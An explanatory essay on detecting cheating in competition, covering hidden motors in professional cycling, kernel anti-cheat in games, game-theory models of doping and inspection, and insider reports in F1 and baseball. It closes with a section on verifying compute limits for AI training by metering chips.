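The UCI made more than 4,000 checks at the 2017 Tour de France. In 2018, its first season of X-ray checks, it made 2,852 magnetic scans and 164 X-ray checks at the Tour, according to the UCI (2018). By 2023, magnetic scans had fallen to 837, while X-ray checks were almost unchanged at 160.

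The UCI's own figures contradict its statement that an official was present before each stage in 2023 to test "all the bikes used at the start". It made 837 scans over 21 stages, an average of 40 a day, in a race that began with 176 riders.

RadioCycling found that officials had tested no bikes on two stages of that Tour, and that the X-ray machine was gone before the final weekend. At the Giro d'Italia, Italy's three-week race, four stages had no tests. Before the decisive time trial up Monte Lussari, officials scanned 158 bikes. Almost all the riders then changed to a lighter bike for the steep final climb, where a motor would help most, and nobody tested those bikes afterwards. The Volta a Catalunya, a leading week-long race, had gone without a test since 2021. The UCI replied that it had made 4,280 checks so far in 2023, including 503 X-rays, and that all were negative.

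The UCI has since relied more on X-rays. It carried out 192 X-ray checks at the 2024 Tour and more than 600 in the first half of the 2025 season, about 24% more than in the same period of 2024, according to the UCI (2025). After each stage of the Tour, officials now check the bikes of the stage winner, the riders in the leaders' jerseys, several riders chosen at random, and anyone whose behaviour seemed suspicious. A video official watches the race for unusual bike changes. In July 2025, Daily Maverick (2025) reported that the UCI was checking up to 60 bikes a day and that all had passed so far.

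### Asking people instead

Nick Raudenski, a former criminal investigator at the US Department of Homeland Security, took over the UCI's programme in May 2024. He compared untargeted bike checks to "throwing your hook out in the middle of a lake". He wanted informants to help him decide which bikes to open, and that September the UCI announced it would pay for useful information about motors, according to Reuters' *Cycling-UCI to rely on informants in fight against tech cheats* (2024). Lappartient said the UCI would verify the information before paying, so that nobody could profit from inventing a story.

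This approach suits motors because a rider probably can't use one alone. Others have to build it, fit it, charge it and get the bike to the rider at the right moment, and any of them might talk. In 2016, a website called Doped Bikes, which claimed to sell motors for racing, was revealed as a trap to see who would try to buy one. Its founders said that an unnamed "UK team boss" had contacted them, but they gave no further detail, so their story is weak evidence. The technique is more promising, because a buyer who approaches a fake seller reveals an intention to cheat before there is any motor to scan.

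### What a thousand clean checks prove

Suppose that a fraction p of all bikes in a race have motors, and that officials check n bikes at random with a perfect test. The chance that every check comes back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean checks, we can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of bikes have motors. In a field of 176 riders, that is about half a rider.

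The real checks fall short of these assumptions. If the scanner finds only a fraction s of the motors it passes over, and a motorised bike is only r times as likely as an ordinary one to be among those checked, the limit becomes roughly

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s × r)

If a scanner catches half of all motors, and cheats hide their special bikes well enough that officials are only a fifth as likely to check them, the limit after 1,000 clean checks rises to 3%, or about five riders in the Tour. At Monte Lussari, r, the relative likelihood of a check, was close to zero for any rider who kept a motor in the climbing bike, so officials learned nothing from that morning's 158 clean scans about what riders used on the climb.

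Scanning the same bikes every day does not help as much as the total number of scans suggests. If the scanner misses half of all motors by chance, a second scan will catch half of those the first one missed. But if the scanner cannot detect a particular type of motor, repeated scans will keep missing it.

Checking winners' bikes is sensible because a motor matters most on the bike that wins. But a rider who knows that officials will X-ray the winning bike could use a motor earlier in the race and change bikes before the finish. A team could also give the motor to a helper who sets the pace for the leader and then drops back, since officials would probably X-ray the leader's bike. Random checks could catch the helper, but they cover few bikes.

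### Deterrence or failure?

The UCI would like to believe that the expectation of being caught stops riders from using motors. Lappartient said in 2021 that the aim was to put doubt in the minds of cheats, not to check every race. According to Cyclingnews, most people in the sport think motors were present in the early 2010s and have since disappeared. Vivax closed in 2020, and there have been few rumours since Van den Driessche's case.

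The highest estimates also predate regular scanning at the Tour. Jean-Pierre Verdy, a former head of testing at the French anti-doping agency, thought that about a dozen motorised bikes might have taken part in the 2015 race, according to DW's *'Mechanical doping' in pro cycling?*. The UCI first used magnetic scanners at the Tour a year later, so even if his estimate was right, it isn't evidence about the races since.

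Amateur cases offer a little more support for deterrence. In 2022 the organisers of a 10 km hill climb in France caught a 73-year-old with a motor after he finished three minutes behind the winner. If riders use motors in races where bikes are not scanned, and officials find none in races where they are, scanning may be deterring their use. But amateurs' motors are likely to be cruder, and a 73-year-old who finishes that close to the winner will attract suspicion even without a scan.

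Those who suspect the UCI is missing motors can point to the weaknesses of its tablets, the untested stages, and how easily riders swap bikes. Raudenski himself thinks the technology exists and that someone with enough money could build a motor that is hard to detect. Stefano Varjas, a Hungarian maker of hidden motors, says he can produce an electromagnetic wheel that leaves no proof once it stops turning. Most people dismiss this as a boast. The claim is hard to believe because the wheel he describes contains permanent magnets, which stay magnetic when the wheel is still.

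A run of clean checks fits both explanations, so more clean checks of the same kind won't show which is right. The UCI could learn more by planting motorised bikes among the teams' bikes without telling its inspectors, and counting how many they find. A laboratory test measures only the scanner, but this would also test whether officials choose the right bikes, follow up odd readings and keep track of bike swaps. Off-the-shelf motors have probably disappeared from races with regular checks, but the clean results are much weaker evidence against a custom-built motor on a bike that officials never see.

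### Searching a player's computer

In shooting games such as Valorant and Counter-Strike 2, cheating programs can aim on the player's behalf, fire as soon as an opponent crosses the sights, or show opponents through walls. The player's computer needs the rough positions of nearby opponents to draw them, so another program on the same machine may be able to read those positions.

Anti-cheat software looks for cheating programs on players' computers while they play. It compares running programs with a list of known cheats, checks that nobody has altered the game's files, and watches for other programs that read or change the game's memory. Publishers also look for suspicious patterns in how people play, much as chess sites do.

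A cheat can defeat this monitoring if it has more control over the computer than the anti-cheat software does. Windows restricts what ordinary programs can do, but its core, the kernel, controls the whole machine. A cheat installed in the kernel can send false information to a monitoring program outside it. Publishers have therefore put part of their anti-cheat software in the kernel. Riot Games did so in 2020 with Vanguard, which it released with Valorant. Vanguard starts when the computer starts, because a cheat that loaded first could hide from it. Activision followed in 2021 with Ricochet for Call of Duty, but Ricochet's kernel component runs only while the game is open.

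Publishers also increasingly rely on security features built into the computer. Battlefield 6, which Electronic Arts (EA) released in 2025, requires Secure Boot, a feature that blocks start-up software that lacks a valid digital signature. But these features can be faulty. In December 2025 Riot announced that some motherboards from several large manufacturers showed a memory protection as on when it had not started properly. The manufacturers issued updates to fix the fault.

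### The case against the search

Anti-cheat software that runs in the kernel could in principle read any bank details, private messages and work on a player's computer, whereas X-raying a bicycle frame shows a cycling official only what is in the frame. In *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, Dorner and Klausner (2024) compared four anti-cheat systems with rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in an operating system. They concluded that two of them, Vanguard and the system used by the competitive gaming platform FACEIT, behaved like rootkits in ways that threatened users' privacy and the integrity of their computers.

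Players also have to trust the company's staff. In 2013 an employee of ESEA, which ran Counter-Strike leagues, used its anti-cheat program to mine bitcoin for himself on about 14,000 players' computers. The company agreed to a $1 million settlement with New Jersey.

Anti-cheat software from honest publishers can also create security risks. In 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had used the anti-cheat driver of the game Genshin Impact to turn off antivirus software before a ransomware attack. The attackers installed the driver themselves, so the victim did not need to have the game. Windows accepted the driver because it had a valid signature.

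Riot has replied that an ordinary program can already read most of a player's personal files, so a publisher that wanted to spy would not need kernel access. This is largely true, but it answers only the privacy objection. A flaw in a kernel driver can give an attacker control of the entire machine, which a flaw in an ordinary program usually can't. Riot's better answer was to offer up to $100,000 to anyone who reported a serious flaw in Vanguard. Players can uninstall the software at any time, but then they can't play the game.

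### What ban figures show

Activision said in February 2025 that it had banned more than 136,000 accounts from ranked play in Call of Duty over the previous few months. EA said that its software had blocked 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper with its controls in the first two days of a Battlefield 6 trial that August. These totals show that many people try to cheat, but they are a poor measure of how well enforcement works. One person can open several accounts or make dozens of attempts, and a total may rise because cheating has increased or because the software has become better at detecting it.

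Riot said in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ranked Valorant games contained a cheater. Each game has ten players, so if games with cheaters usually contain just one, fewer than one player in 1,000 is cheating at any time. At a rate of exactly one in 1,000, a perfect check of 1,000 random players would find no cheaters 37% of the time, so cycling could have as much cheating as Valorant and still produce 1,000 clean checks in a row. Riot can't count the cheaters it misses, so the true rate for Valorant is presumably higher.

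In *Anti-Cheat: Attacks and the Effectiveness of Client-Side Defences* (2024), Collins and colleagues at the University of Birmingham used the market for cheats, rather than publishers' figures, to judge anti-cheat software. Good defences should make cheats more expensive and less reliable, and they found that cheats for the games with the strongest defences did tend to be both. They also estimated that 80 websites selling cheats in Europe and North America earned between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year.

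Prices also depend on a game's popularity and the number of competing sellers, so they are an imperfect measure of difficulty. But they are good evidence that a search can be worthwhile without catching everyone, because searching makes cheating more expensive and less reliable. The UCI has no comparable price data, since anyone who sells hidden motors to professionals does so privately.

### Computers the player doesn't own

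For important tournaments, organisers can bring the players together and supply the computers. They choose the software, control what players install, and put officials behind the players' chairs. Players usually still bring their own keyboard and mouse.

Searching competitors' equipment makes cheating much harder, but not impossible. At a Counter-Strike event in Shanghai in October 2018, officials found a cheating program on the computer used by Nikhil Kumawat, an Indian professional known as "Forsaken". He tried to stop an official from examining the machine. The organisers disqualified his team, and the Esports Integrity Commission later banned him for five years. Because an official at Kumawat's desk could check the computer as soon as the official became suspicious, Kumawat had no time to get rid of the evidence.

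Officials have much less control over online events, and a strict rule that punishes anyone with a cheat on their computer could punish honest players. In March 2024, a hacker gave cheats to two professionals during their matches in the North American finals of the Apex Legends Global Series, which were played remotely. One could see his opponents through walls, and the other's gun aimed automatically. Neither had asked for the cheats, and EA postponed the event.

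Supplying computers works for a few dozen professionals, but a publisher can't do it for millions of people playing at home, so it has to search their machines or look at how they play.

### A keyboard that does one small thing

In July 2024 the hardware company Razer added a feature called Snap Tap to some of its keyboards. Unlike a hidden motor, the feature was public knowledge, because Razer advertised it and anyone could buy it.

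In Counter-Strike 2, a player who shoots while running will usually miss. The quickest way to stop is to tap the key for the opposite direction, so a player running left releases the left key and taps the right one. The timing is difficult, and good players practise this movement for years. If the player presses the second key too early, the two commands cancel each other and the character slows down gradually, and if the player presses it too late, there is a moment with no command.

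With Snap Tap on, the keyboard registers only the last pressed of two keys, even if the other is still down. The player can hold the left key and tap the right one, and the keyboard switches perfectly every time. The player still decides when to stop, so Snap Tap helps much less than a program that aims, but it automates a skill that separates good players from average ones.

Defenders of the keyboard could argue that it was like a better mouse, which has always been legal, and that anyone could buy one. Players had also long used short scripts in the game's own settings to do much the same thing. Valve, the publisher of Counter-Strike 2, had tolerated those scripts, so it could not easily object to the keyboard alone.

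On 19 August 2024 Valve banned players from automating several actions with a single input, whether by script or by hardware. It said it might remove players it suspected of doing so from matches on its official servers. It also changed the game so that scripts combining several movement or attack commands no longer worked. Snap Tap breaks the rule because one press both releases the first key and activates the second. A fast keyboard remains legal because each press still produces one action. The FIA similarly lets a car carry out a gear change but requires the driver to request it.

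Valve banned the use of Snap Tap rather than the keyboards that offer it, which people also use for typing and other games, so it does not need to search for the keyboards. Its servers receive every command a player sends, and the timing can reveal Snap Tap because even an expert sometimes presses the second key a few thousandths of a second too early or too late, while the feature never does. A very precise player might still look automated, and an honest one might forget to turn the feature off. Removing a player from a match is a mild enough penalty to allow for such mistakes, so Valve does not need the near-certainty that a permanent ban would require.

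## What makes competitors comply when cheating would pay?

Valve can remove a player from a match on modest evidence because the penalty is light. But a light penalty deters cheating only if detection is almost certain. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker based a theory of law enforcement on this trade-off between the severity of a penalty and the likelihood of detection, and other economists have since applied it to doping in sport.

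Suppose that cheating gains a team g if nobody detects it and costs the team L if somebody does, and that the chance of detection is p. A team that cares only about the average outcome will comply if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

p × L ≥ (1 − p) × g, which gives p ≥ g ÷ (g + L)

If a team would gain 10 by cheating and, if caught, would lose that gain plus another 40, it will comply once the chance of detection reaches 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If the only penalty beyond losing the gain is a fine worth 0.1, the chance has to be 10 ÷ 10.1, or 99%. If the penalty only takes back the gain, the team still benefits on average from cheating unless detection is certain. Disqualification deters somewhat more, because the team also loses the place it would have earned honestly.

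The formula treats heavier penalties and better detection as substitutes, which implies that a governing body could save money by inspecting rarely and punishing severely. Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, reviews the objections. Severe penalties do enormous harm when they fall on innocent people. Research on law enforcement also suggests that raising fines does little to deter offenders, whereas raising the chance of detection does seem to deter them.

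### If the rival may be cheating

The simple model leaves out the other competitors. *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) describes a game in which two equally good athletes each decide whether to take a drug. The drug guarantees victory over a clean opponent. If both take it, or neither does, each has an even chance of the prize.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, a doper has a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure costs 200. The expected cost of doping is then 20, and an athlete can expect these payoffs:

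| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete stays clean | 50 | 0 |
| Athlete dopes | 80 | 30 |

Doping is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both athletes dope and expect 30 each, instead of the 50 each they would have had if both had stayed clean. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. An athlete who only suspects the rival of doping still has reason to dope. Mosley feared the same thing in Formula 1 in 2000, when he said that honest people had to cheat to be competitive.

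The dilemma disappears when the expected cost of doping exceeds half the prize. In this example, the chance of exposure would have to rise above 25%. Raising it only to 20% would leave the athletes worse off, because both would still dope but expect only 10 each. The sport could instead reduce the prize to less than 40, though few sports would want to make winning less valuable. Haugen (2004) concluded in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* that better testing may not be the most efficient remedy.

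*The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) allows for athletes of unequal ability. Suppose a favourite wins 80% of clean contests. If only the favourite dopes, that rises to 90%, and if only the underdog dopes, the underdog's chance rises from 20% to 50%. Each athlete who dopes loses the equivalent of 15% of the prize, in money, health or conscience.

Against a clean favourite, the underdog has good reason to dope, because doping adds 30 percentage points to the underdog's chance of winning. The favourite then has reason to dope too, since this restores the favourite's 80% chance. Once the favourite dopes, the drug adds only 10 points to the underdog's chance, too little to justify doping, so the underdog stops and the favourite no longer needs the drug either. Neither athlete can settle on one choice, so in equilibrium each dopes some of the time. With these numbers the favourite dopes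 75% of the time and the underdog 25%, so an inspector who assumed that only weak competitors need to cheat would focus on the athlete who dopes less often.

Berentsen also found that if tests sometimes flag clean athletes, a uniform fine large enough to deter a weak athlete from doping may also deter that athlete from competing. He proposed fining offenders more if they won. A weak clean athlete then risks little by entering, but has less to gain by doping to win.

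These models make strong assumptions. *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) lists those of the original game, including that athletes are equally good, that tests never accuse the innocent, and that a doped athlete always beats a clean one. In the paper's version with many athletes, either everyone dopes or nobody does if the prize falls by the same amount from each place to the next. With other prize structures, some athletes may dope while others stay clean, and the outcome becomes harder to predict as the number of athletes grows.

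The least realistic assumption is that doping always works. In 2026 the first Enhanced Games allowed athletes to take performance-enhancing drugs. In *Enhanced but not superior*, Azevedo, Coutinho and colleagues (2026) compared the results of 42 competitors with world records and the competitors' own earlier bests, and concluded that the enhanced athletes were not superior. Some athletes may have been past their peak, so the comparison can't establish how well the drugs work, but it suggests that they don't guarantee victory. The dilemma still arises, though, if athletes believe that doping works.

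Athletes may also dislike winning unfairly. In *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, Eber showed that a preference for fair play can make staying clean the best response to a clean rival. Both athletes would then be happiest if nobody doped, but doping remains the safer choice for anyone who doubts that their rival is clean. In that case, a governing body can achieve a lot by convincing competitors that their rivals are clean. Publicizing how many cheats it has caught may instead make competitors more suspicious of each other.

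### Why inspectors stop looking

So far we have treated the chance of detection as fixed, but someone has to decide whether to pay for each inspection. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s to analyse arms control, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995).

In Kirstein's version, an athlete and an inspector choose at the same time. If the inspector always tested, the athlete would stay clean and the tests would waste money, but if the inspector never tested, the athlete would dope. In equilibrium, both must be unpredictable, and each one's payoffs determine the other's behaviour.

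With the earlier figures, a gain of 10 from doping and a loss of 40 if caught, the athlete is indifferent between doping and staying clean when the inspector tests 20% of the time. If a test costs the inspector 1 and undetected doping does harm worth 20, the inspector is indifferent about testing when 5% of athletes dope, because 5% of 20 is 1. If the sport then imposes a heavier penalty that doubles the difference between getting away with doping and getting caught, from 50 to 100, the inspector needs to test only 10% of the time. But 5% of athletes still dope, because the penalty doesn't change the cost of a test or the harm from undetected doping.

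This result depends on the inspector being free to stop testing. If the inspector commits to testing slightly more than 20% of the time, athletes do best to stay clean. Sports can make such commitments. The FIA requires teams to present both cars for inspection at every event, even if the teams have recently followed the rules, and the UCI checks the bike of every stage winner at the Tour de France.

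Such commitments are hard to keep. *On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004) explains that if testing eliminated doping, the governing body would find it difficult to justify spending so much on testing clean athletes. The UCI cut its magnetic scans at the Tour by more than two-thirds between 2018 and 2023, having found no motors there. It may have had other reasons, but the model predicts that a long run of clean results will tempt an inspector to spend less on testing.

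Kirstein also considered tests that are free but sometimes wrong. If the inspector punishes everyone regardless of the result, athletes have no reason to stay clean. Compliance is highest when the inspector never punishes after a negative result and only sometimes punishes after a positive one. Even then some athletes dope, because an inspector who was sure that everyone was clean would dismiss every positive result as an error.

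### How many athletes dope?

Positive tests don't reliably show how common doping is. In the late 1990s, laboratories accredited by the International Olympic Committee found banned substances in about 1.6% of samples, according to Berentsen. That figure could mean that few athletes doped or that tests missed most of those who did.

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 competitors at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. To protect the athletes, the survey hid which question each person was answering. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete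 answered whether they had knowingly broken the doping rules in the past 12 months.

Nobody who sees a "yes" can tell what it means, but the overall rate can be worked out. About a third of athletes get the harmless question, and half of those should say yes. If π is the share of athletes who doped, then

share answering yes = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × π)

Ulrich and colleagues used survey answers to estimate that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year. Only 0.5% of doping tests at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games were positive.

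The survey covered a whole year, whereas a urine test at a championship can detect only what is still in the body, and athletes know when championships take place. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of figure is very large.

Critics have focused on whether athletes followed the instructions. Someone in a hurry might click at random, or answer the birthday question even when directed to the doping question, and would then say yes about half the time. The formula would estimate that 50% of such people had doped. This could inflate the overall estimate, but probably not by much. If only 20% of the athletes at the World Championships had doped, nearly four in five would have had to answer this way to produce an estimate of 43.6%. Such answers could not raise a lower rate to 57.1%, because they pull the estimate toward 50%.

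Petróczi and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, used a different indirect method at the same two events and estimated that 21% of athletes had doped at the World Championships and 11% at the Pan-Arab Games. They also found signs that many athletes had not followed the instructions, and warned against assuming that the higher estimate must be nearer the truth. That warning is fair, but their method put the use of vitamins, minerals and herbal supplements at the Pan-Arab Games at about 9%, which is hard to believe of elite athletes, and Ulrich and colleagues had put it at 70%. The lower doping figures are therefore probably too low. The true rate in 2011 remains uncertain, though on either set of estimates far more athletes doped than failed a test. Neither survey provides much evidence about other sports or about athletics today.

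These figures allow a rough check of the deterrence model. If 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships were doping, tests were random and there were no false positives, a doper had a 1.1% chance of failing any one test. To deter doping at those odds, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 80 times the gain from doping. With ten such independent tests a year, the risk would rise to about 11% and the loss would have to be about eight times the gain. A top athlete might lose that much from a long ban, but many others would not.

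The model therefore explains why so many athletes might dope better than it explains why the rest do not. Even on the highest estimate of doping at the World Championships, more than half the athletes stayed clean, although their chance of failing a test was apparently tiny. Some may have overestimated the risk or lacked access to drugs, but many probably did not want to cheat.

### What insiders know

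People other than inspectors can also expose a cheat. In 2007 Nigel Stepney, a senior Ferrari engineer, passed about 780 pages of confidential technical documents to Mike Coughlan, McLaren's chief designer. Scrutineers could not have found the documents by examining McLaren's car, but when Coughlan's wife took them to a copying shop in Surrey, an employee noticed that they belonged to Ferrari and alerted the team.

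The World Motor Sport Council ruled in July that McLaren had broken the rules by possessing the documents, but imposed no penalty because it lacked evidence that the team had used them. It had treated Benetton's launch control much the same way in 1994. McLaren's drivers then fell out with the team. Fernando Alonso quarrelled with Ron Dennis at the Hungarian Grand Prix in August and mentioned emails about Ferrari. Dennis said he reported this to Mosley himself.

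The FIA wrote to McLaren's three drivers, promising not to act against them over anything they disclosed and warning of serious consequences if they withheld anything. Alonso and the test driver, Pedro de la Rosa, handed over emails discussing Ferrari's weight distribution and other details from Stepney. In September the Council took away all McLaren's points in the constructors' championship and fined the team $100 million, less the income it lost with those points. The drivers kept their points. Ferrari dismissed Stepney, and McLaren suspended Coughlan.

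The fine made the loss from being caught enormous, but detection had depended on a shop employee's curiosity and a quarrel between a driver and his boss. A team planning a similar offence could reasonably have thought it was unlikely to be caught. However, someone is more likely to talk when more people know about a breach, and a racing team can't make much use of a rival's designs without telling its engineers.

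The Houston Astros, a baseball team, kept a secret among many more people. A catcher uses hand signals, called signs, to tell the pitcher which kind of pitch to throw. A batter who knows what is coming has a large advantage. Players on the field may try to read the other team's signs by eye, but Major League Baseball forbids using electronic equipment to do it. During home games in 2017, the Astros used a camera in centre field to watch the catcher on a screen near their dugout. If the sign was for a slower pitch, a player banged on a rubbish bin to warn the batter. The team won the World Series that year.

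Everyone in the stadium could hear the banging, and Danny Farquhar, a pitcher for the Chicago White Sox, noticed it in September 2017. But the scheme became public only in November 2019, when Mike Fiers, who had pitched for the Astros in 2017 and since moved to another team, described it to the sports website The Athletic. Tony Adams, a fan who now knew what to listen for, then went through the two-year-old recordings of the team's home games and found more than 1,100 bangs.

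The league's investigators interviewed 68 people, including 23 current and former Astros players. In January 2020 the commissioner, Rob Manfred, suspended the general manager, Jeff Luhnow, and the field manager, A. J. Hinch, for a season, and the team's owner dismissed both the same day. Manfred fined the team $5 million, the most the league's constitution allowed, and took away its first two choices in each of the next two drafts of new players. The team kept its title. The league penalized no players, because it had promised them immunity in return for honest testimony.

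Manfred probably could not have established the facts so quickly without promising the players immunity, but the promise meant that the people who had benefited most directly went unpunished. Some players called Fiers a snitch, and he received death threats, which may discourage others from reporting cheating.

Punishing managers when the people under them cheat gives managers a reason to prevent it. But Wu (2019) showed in a theoretical model that making managers liable as well as contestants reduces cheating only if the fines are high enough, and otherwise increases it overall. The $5 million fine was small for a leading baseball team, and the season-long suspensions and lost draft choices were probably more effective.

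Governing bodies can also ask the loser whether the winner cheated. In the model of Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, the inspector tests the winner only if the loser says yes. An honest loser can't be sure, because the winner may just have been better. But if a cheat always beats an honest competitor, a cheat who loses knows that the winner cheated too. With suitable rewards and penalties, only cheating losers accuse winners. This reduces both testing and cheating, provided that the penalties are large enough. Real cheats are less certain of winning, so a loser's suspicion is weaker evidence than the model assumes.

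### The FIA's powers in 2026

The FIA now has rules for getting information from insiders. Under its general provisions of February 2026, a team may not in any way stop current or former staff from giving the FIA confidential information that might bear on the team's compliance. Whistleblowers can report concerns through a confidential hotline. The FIA may grant partial or total immunity to anyone who discloses a breach or provides evidence of one. In deciding, it considers whether it already had the information, how serious the case is and how fully the person cooperates. The person has to tell the whole truth and cooperate until the case ends, after which the FIA cannot withdraw the immunity. The judges may let the person testify anonymously if there is good reason.

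During an investigation, the FIA can demand access to phones, computers and other devices that belong to a team or its staff, and copy the data. It must have reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a breach and must give the team a written summary of those grounds. The team can challenge the demand before the FIA's International Tribunal. Refusing without a legal reason is a breach in itself, and the judges may infer that whatever the team withheld would have harmed its case. Benetton paid a $100,000 fine for withholding its source code in 1994, but a team that did so now would risk losing the whole case.

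The FIA normally has the burden of proof. As in chess, the judges must be comfortably satisfied that a team broke a rule. Liability is strict, so the FIA does not have to show that the team was even careless. Some rules place the burden on the competitor, who must show that its version of the facts is more likely than not to be true. The rule requiring teams to satisfy the FIA that their cars are legal arguably does this.

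Rival teams can also file complaints, but they must include valid evidence or strong indications of a breach and keep the complaint confidential. The €10,000 fee and €40,000 deposit are small beside the well over €100 million a Formula 1 team spends each year and the millions that a place in the championship can be worth. The evidence requirement is probably the main obstacle, because the evidence a rival most needs is inside another team's factory. A team can instead protest to the stewards for a deposit of €20,000, ten times the previous sum, according to PlanetF1's *FIA enforces increased €20,000 protest fee*.

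Penalties can include closer monitoring, loss of licences and suspension from competition, in addition to the general sanctions in the FIA's other codes. Concealment, dishonesty and failure to cooperate make a penalty heavier, while a voluntary confession makes it lighter. Only drivers and certain senior staff can be fined individually, and in other cases the team pays. The FIA has five years to prosecute, but if a team hid the offence, the period begins only when the FIA learns of it. This makes concealment less attractive, because a team can't escape prosecution by keeping a breach secret for five years.

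### Settlements and public findings

The FIA can also settle a case, as it did over Ferrari's engine in 2020 and Red Bull's overspend in 2022. If the evidence is weak, a settlement may deter cheating better than a trial because the penalty, though lighter, is more certain. Suppose the FIA catches 30% of cheats but can prove only half of those cases, and that a cheat gains 10 if unpunished and loses 40 if punished. The expected gain is 8.5 (85% of 10) and the expected loss is 6 (15% of 40), so cheating is worthwhile. If every team the FIA caught instead accepted a penalty of 25, the expected gain would fall to 7 (70% of 10) and the expected loss would rise to 7.5 (30% of 25), so cheating would no longer be worthwhile.

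But innocent teams might also settle to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a hearing. And other teams can weigh the penalty against the gain from cheating only if they know what the penalty was, as they did with Red Bull but not with Ferrari. Under the 2026 rules, the FIA may publish a summary of any settlement, including the breach and the sanctions, but it doesn't have to.

A governing body has a motive to keep doping quiet. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2014) added customers to the inspection game and found that customers who leave a sport after a scandal can make doping worse, because they give the organiser less reason to look for it. In their model, transparent testing is necessary to solve this problem but not sufficient. If spectators can see how much testing an organiser does, they can tell a clean sport from one that avoids looking for doping.

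Unlike a confidential settlement, a public hearing can also establish what a disputed rule means, and it shows other teams what evidence was enough to convict. The July and September decisions against McLaren showed that possessing a rival's documents was a breach, but that evidence of using them would bring a far heavier penalty.

The FIA would do best to keep settling cases that are hard to prove, but to publish the breach, the main evidence and the penalty every time. If a team will not admit a breach, the FIA should either take the case to a hearing or say publicly that it could not prove one. Some teams would refuse to settle on those terms, and the FIA would lose some of the resulting cases. But rivals would no longer have to guess whether a competitor had been heavily punished for cheating or had done nothing wrong.

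## Which limits on AI could be checked by the methods sport uses?

AI developers have at least as much to gain from a hidden advantage as racing teams do, and some now propose limits on their own systems' capabilities. Inspectors enforcing such limits could examine the same three things as racing inspectors: the inputs to development, the equipment and its behaviour. Formula 1 inspectors get their firmest evidence from the equipment, but in AI the equipment is the least informative of the three. AI inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on inputs, chiefly computing power, and on tests of what the finished system can do.

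The systems in question are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, computers adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the computers adjust it to favour the kinds of answers that scored well. The result is a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds.

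### Metering the chips

Both stages need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives several reasons to meter this processing, known as compute. Developers can't do without it, and the amount used to train leading models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips fill large buildings, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips and governments can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

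The sum an inspector would do resembles Formula 1's formula for airflow simulations:

operations = chips × seconds × operations each chip completes per second

Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. A developer with 30,000 chips would reach the limit after 10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, the site uses about 30 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

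Under one scheme the Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the chips would check for the notification before granting access. The scheme would work less well for a developer such as Google, which owns its data centres and would be checking itself. That would repeat the main weakness of Formula 1's limits on simulations, which depend on teams to declare the computers they use.

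The remedy is to get a list of chips from someone other than the developer, such as the manufacturers, who know how many they have sold and to whom. Inspectors could give each chip an identifier, as the FIA does with the parts of its control system, and visit data centres to check that the chips are at their recorded locations. A random sample would be enough. By the calculation used for hidden motors, if 1% of the listed chips were missing, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of revealing it. For an owner of 100,000 chips, that 1% would be 1,000 chips, which would take about eight years to complete the run in the example.

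This is a better check than most of cycling's, because inspectors would choose from the manufacturer's list rather than from what the competitor presents. But it can't find chips that are no longer on the list. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, though probably spread among many buyers. The Board adds that a developer could rent computing power in a country outside the agreement.

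Inspectors would also want to know what the chips they found were doing. The Board suggests tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips. A meter can show that a supposedly idle hall is running. Traffic between the chips may help to show why, because chips training a model together exchange updates constantly, whereas chips answering customers' questions can work in smaller groups. Neither device measures the computation itself. An operator could also run a second cable around the meter, as Toyota let air in around its restrictor, so inspectors would have to trace the whole power supply and compare the readings with independent evidence, such as the electricity company's records.

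Cheating would be harder if chips could prove what computations they had run. According to the Board, expert opinion ranges from thinking such a system could be built in two years for tens of millions of dollars to thinking it is impossible. The Board also suggests a neutral data centre, which rival parties would build and guard together. The FIA reached a similar solution when it stopped searching the teams' computers for traction control and required every team to use a standard computer.

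### A limit that would have to keep falling

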